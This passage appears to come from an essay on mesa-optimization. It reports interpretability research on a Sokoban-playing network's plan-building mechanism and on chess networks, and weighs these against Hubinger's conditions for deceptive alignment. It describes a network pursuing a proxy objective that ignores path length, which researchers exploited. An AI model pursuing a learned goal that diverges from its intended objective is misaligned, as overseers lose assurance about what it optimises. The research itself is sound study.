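In 2024 the researchers found no sign that the network assigns values to complete plans and picks the best one, and they concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. In 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The network has a separate set of internal maps for each direction of movement. A high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. These high values form paths, which small filters extend one square at a time from both ends. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can develop. If two paths for the same box compete, the one with stronger values suppresses the other.

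To test this account, the researchers repeatedly cleared the remembered values from the 59 maps that hold the plan, which reduced the success rate by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 maps reduced it by 10.5%. They also strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, and the network then solved a 40-by-40-square level despite training only on 10-by-10 levels. A network that applies the same filters repeatedly can therefore avoid the failure on larger inputs that Hubinger expected from written-out loops, at least after some adjustment.

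This procedure falls between Vendrov's and Wentworth's ideas of search. It builds alternatives, removes those that fail and selects one that works, without going through a list of complete plans. It does this on levels that were not in the training data.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a solution that pursues a goal. They also found a small difference between its objective and the reward. Training penalises every step, which favours shorter paths, but the values that represent a path don't record its length. The network usually takes the shorter path because it connects the box to the target first. The researchers exploited this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

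The difference is harmless here, but it resembles the proxies that Hubinger and colleagues expected when computation is limited. Choosing the first complete path avoids the extra steps needed to compare path lengths.

### Search for a move and a lasting goal

A network that searches for a solution to the current puzzle may have no goal beyond solving that puzzle. Deceptive alignment requires much more, including a goal that extends past the next update to the network's weights. The Sokoban studies found plans for moving boxes within one level, and the chess studies found look-ahead from one position. Neither set of studies tested whether a network has an objective that lasts from one task to the next.

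Strong play doesn't require a plan that lasts from one move to the next. Ruoss and colleagues describe a game in which their network could force checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Both counted as certain wins in its training data, so training didn't favor the faster one. The network also isn't given its earlier moves, so it may switch to another winning line on the next turn, and it sometimes fails to finish a won game. To prevent this, the researchers have Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five are almost certain to win.
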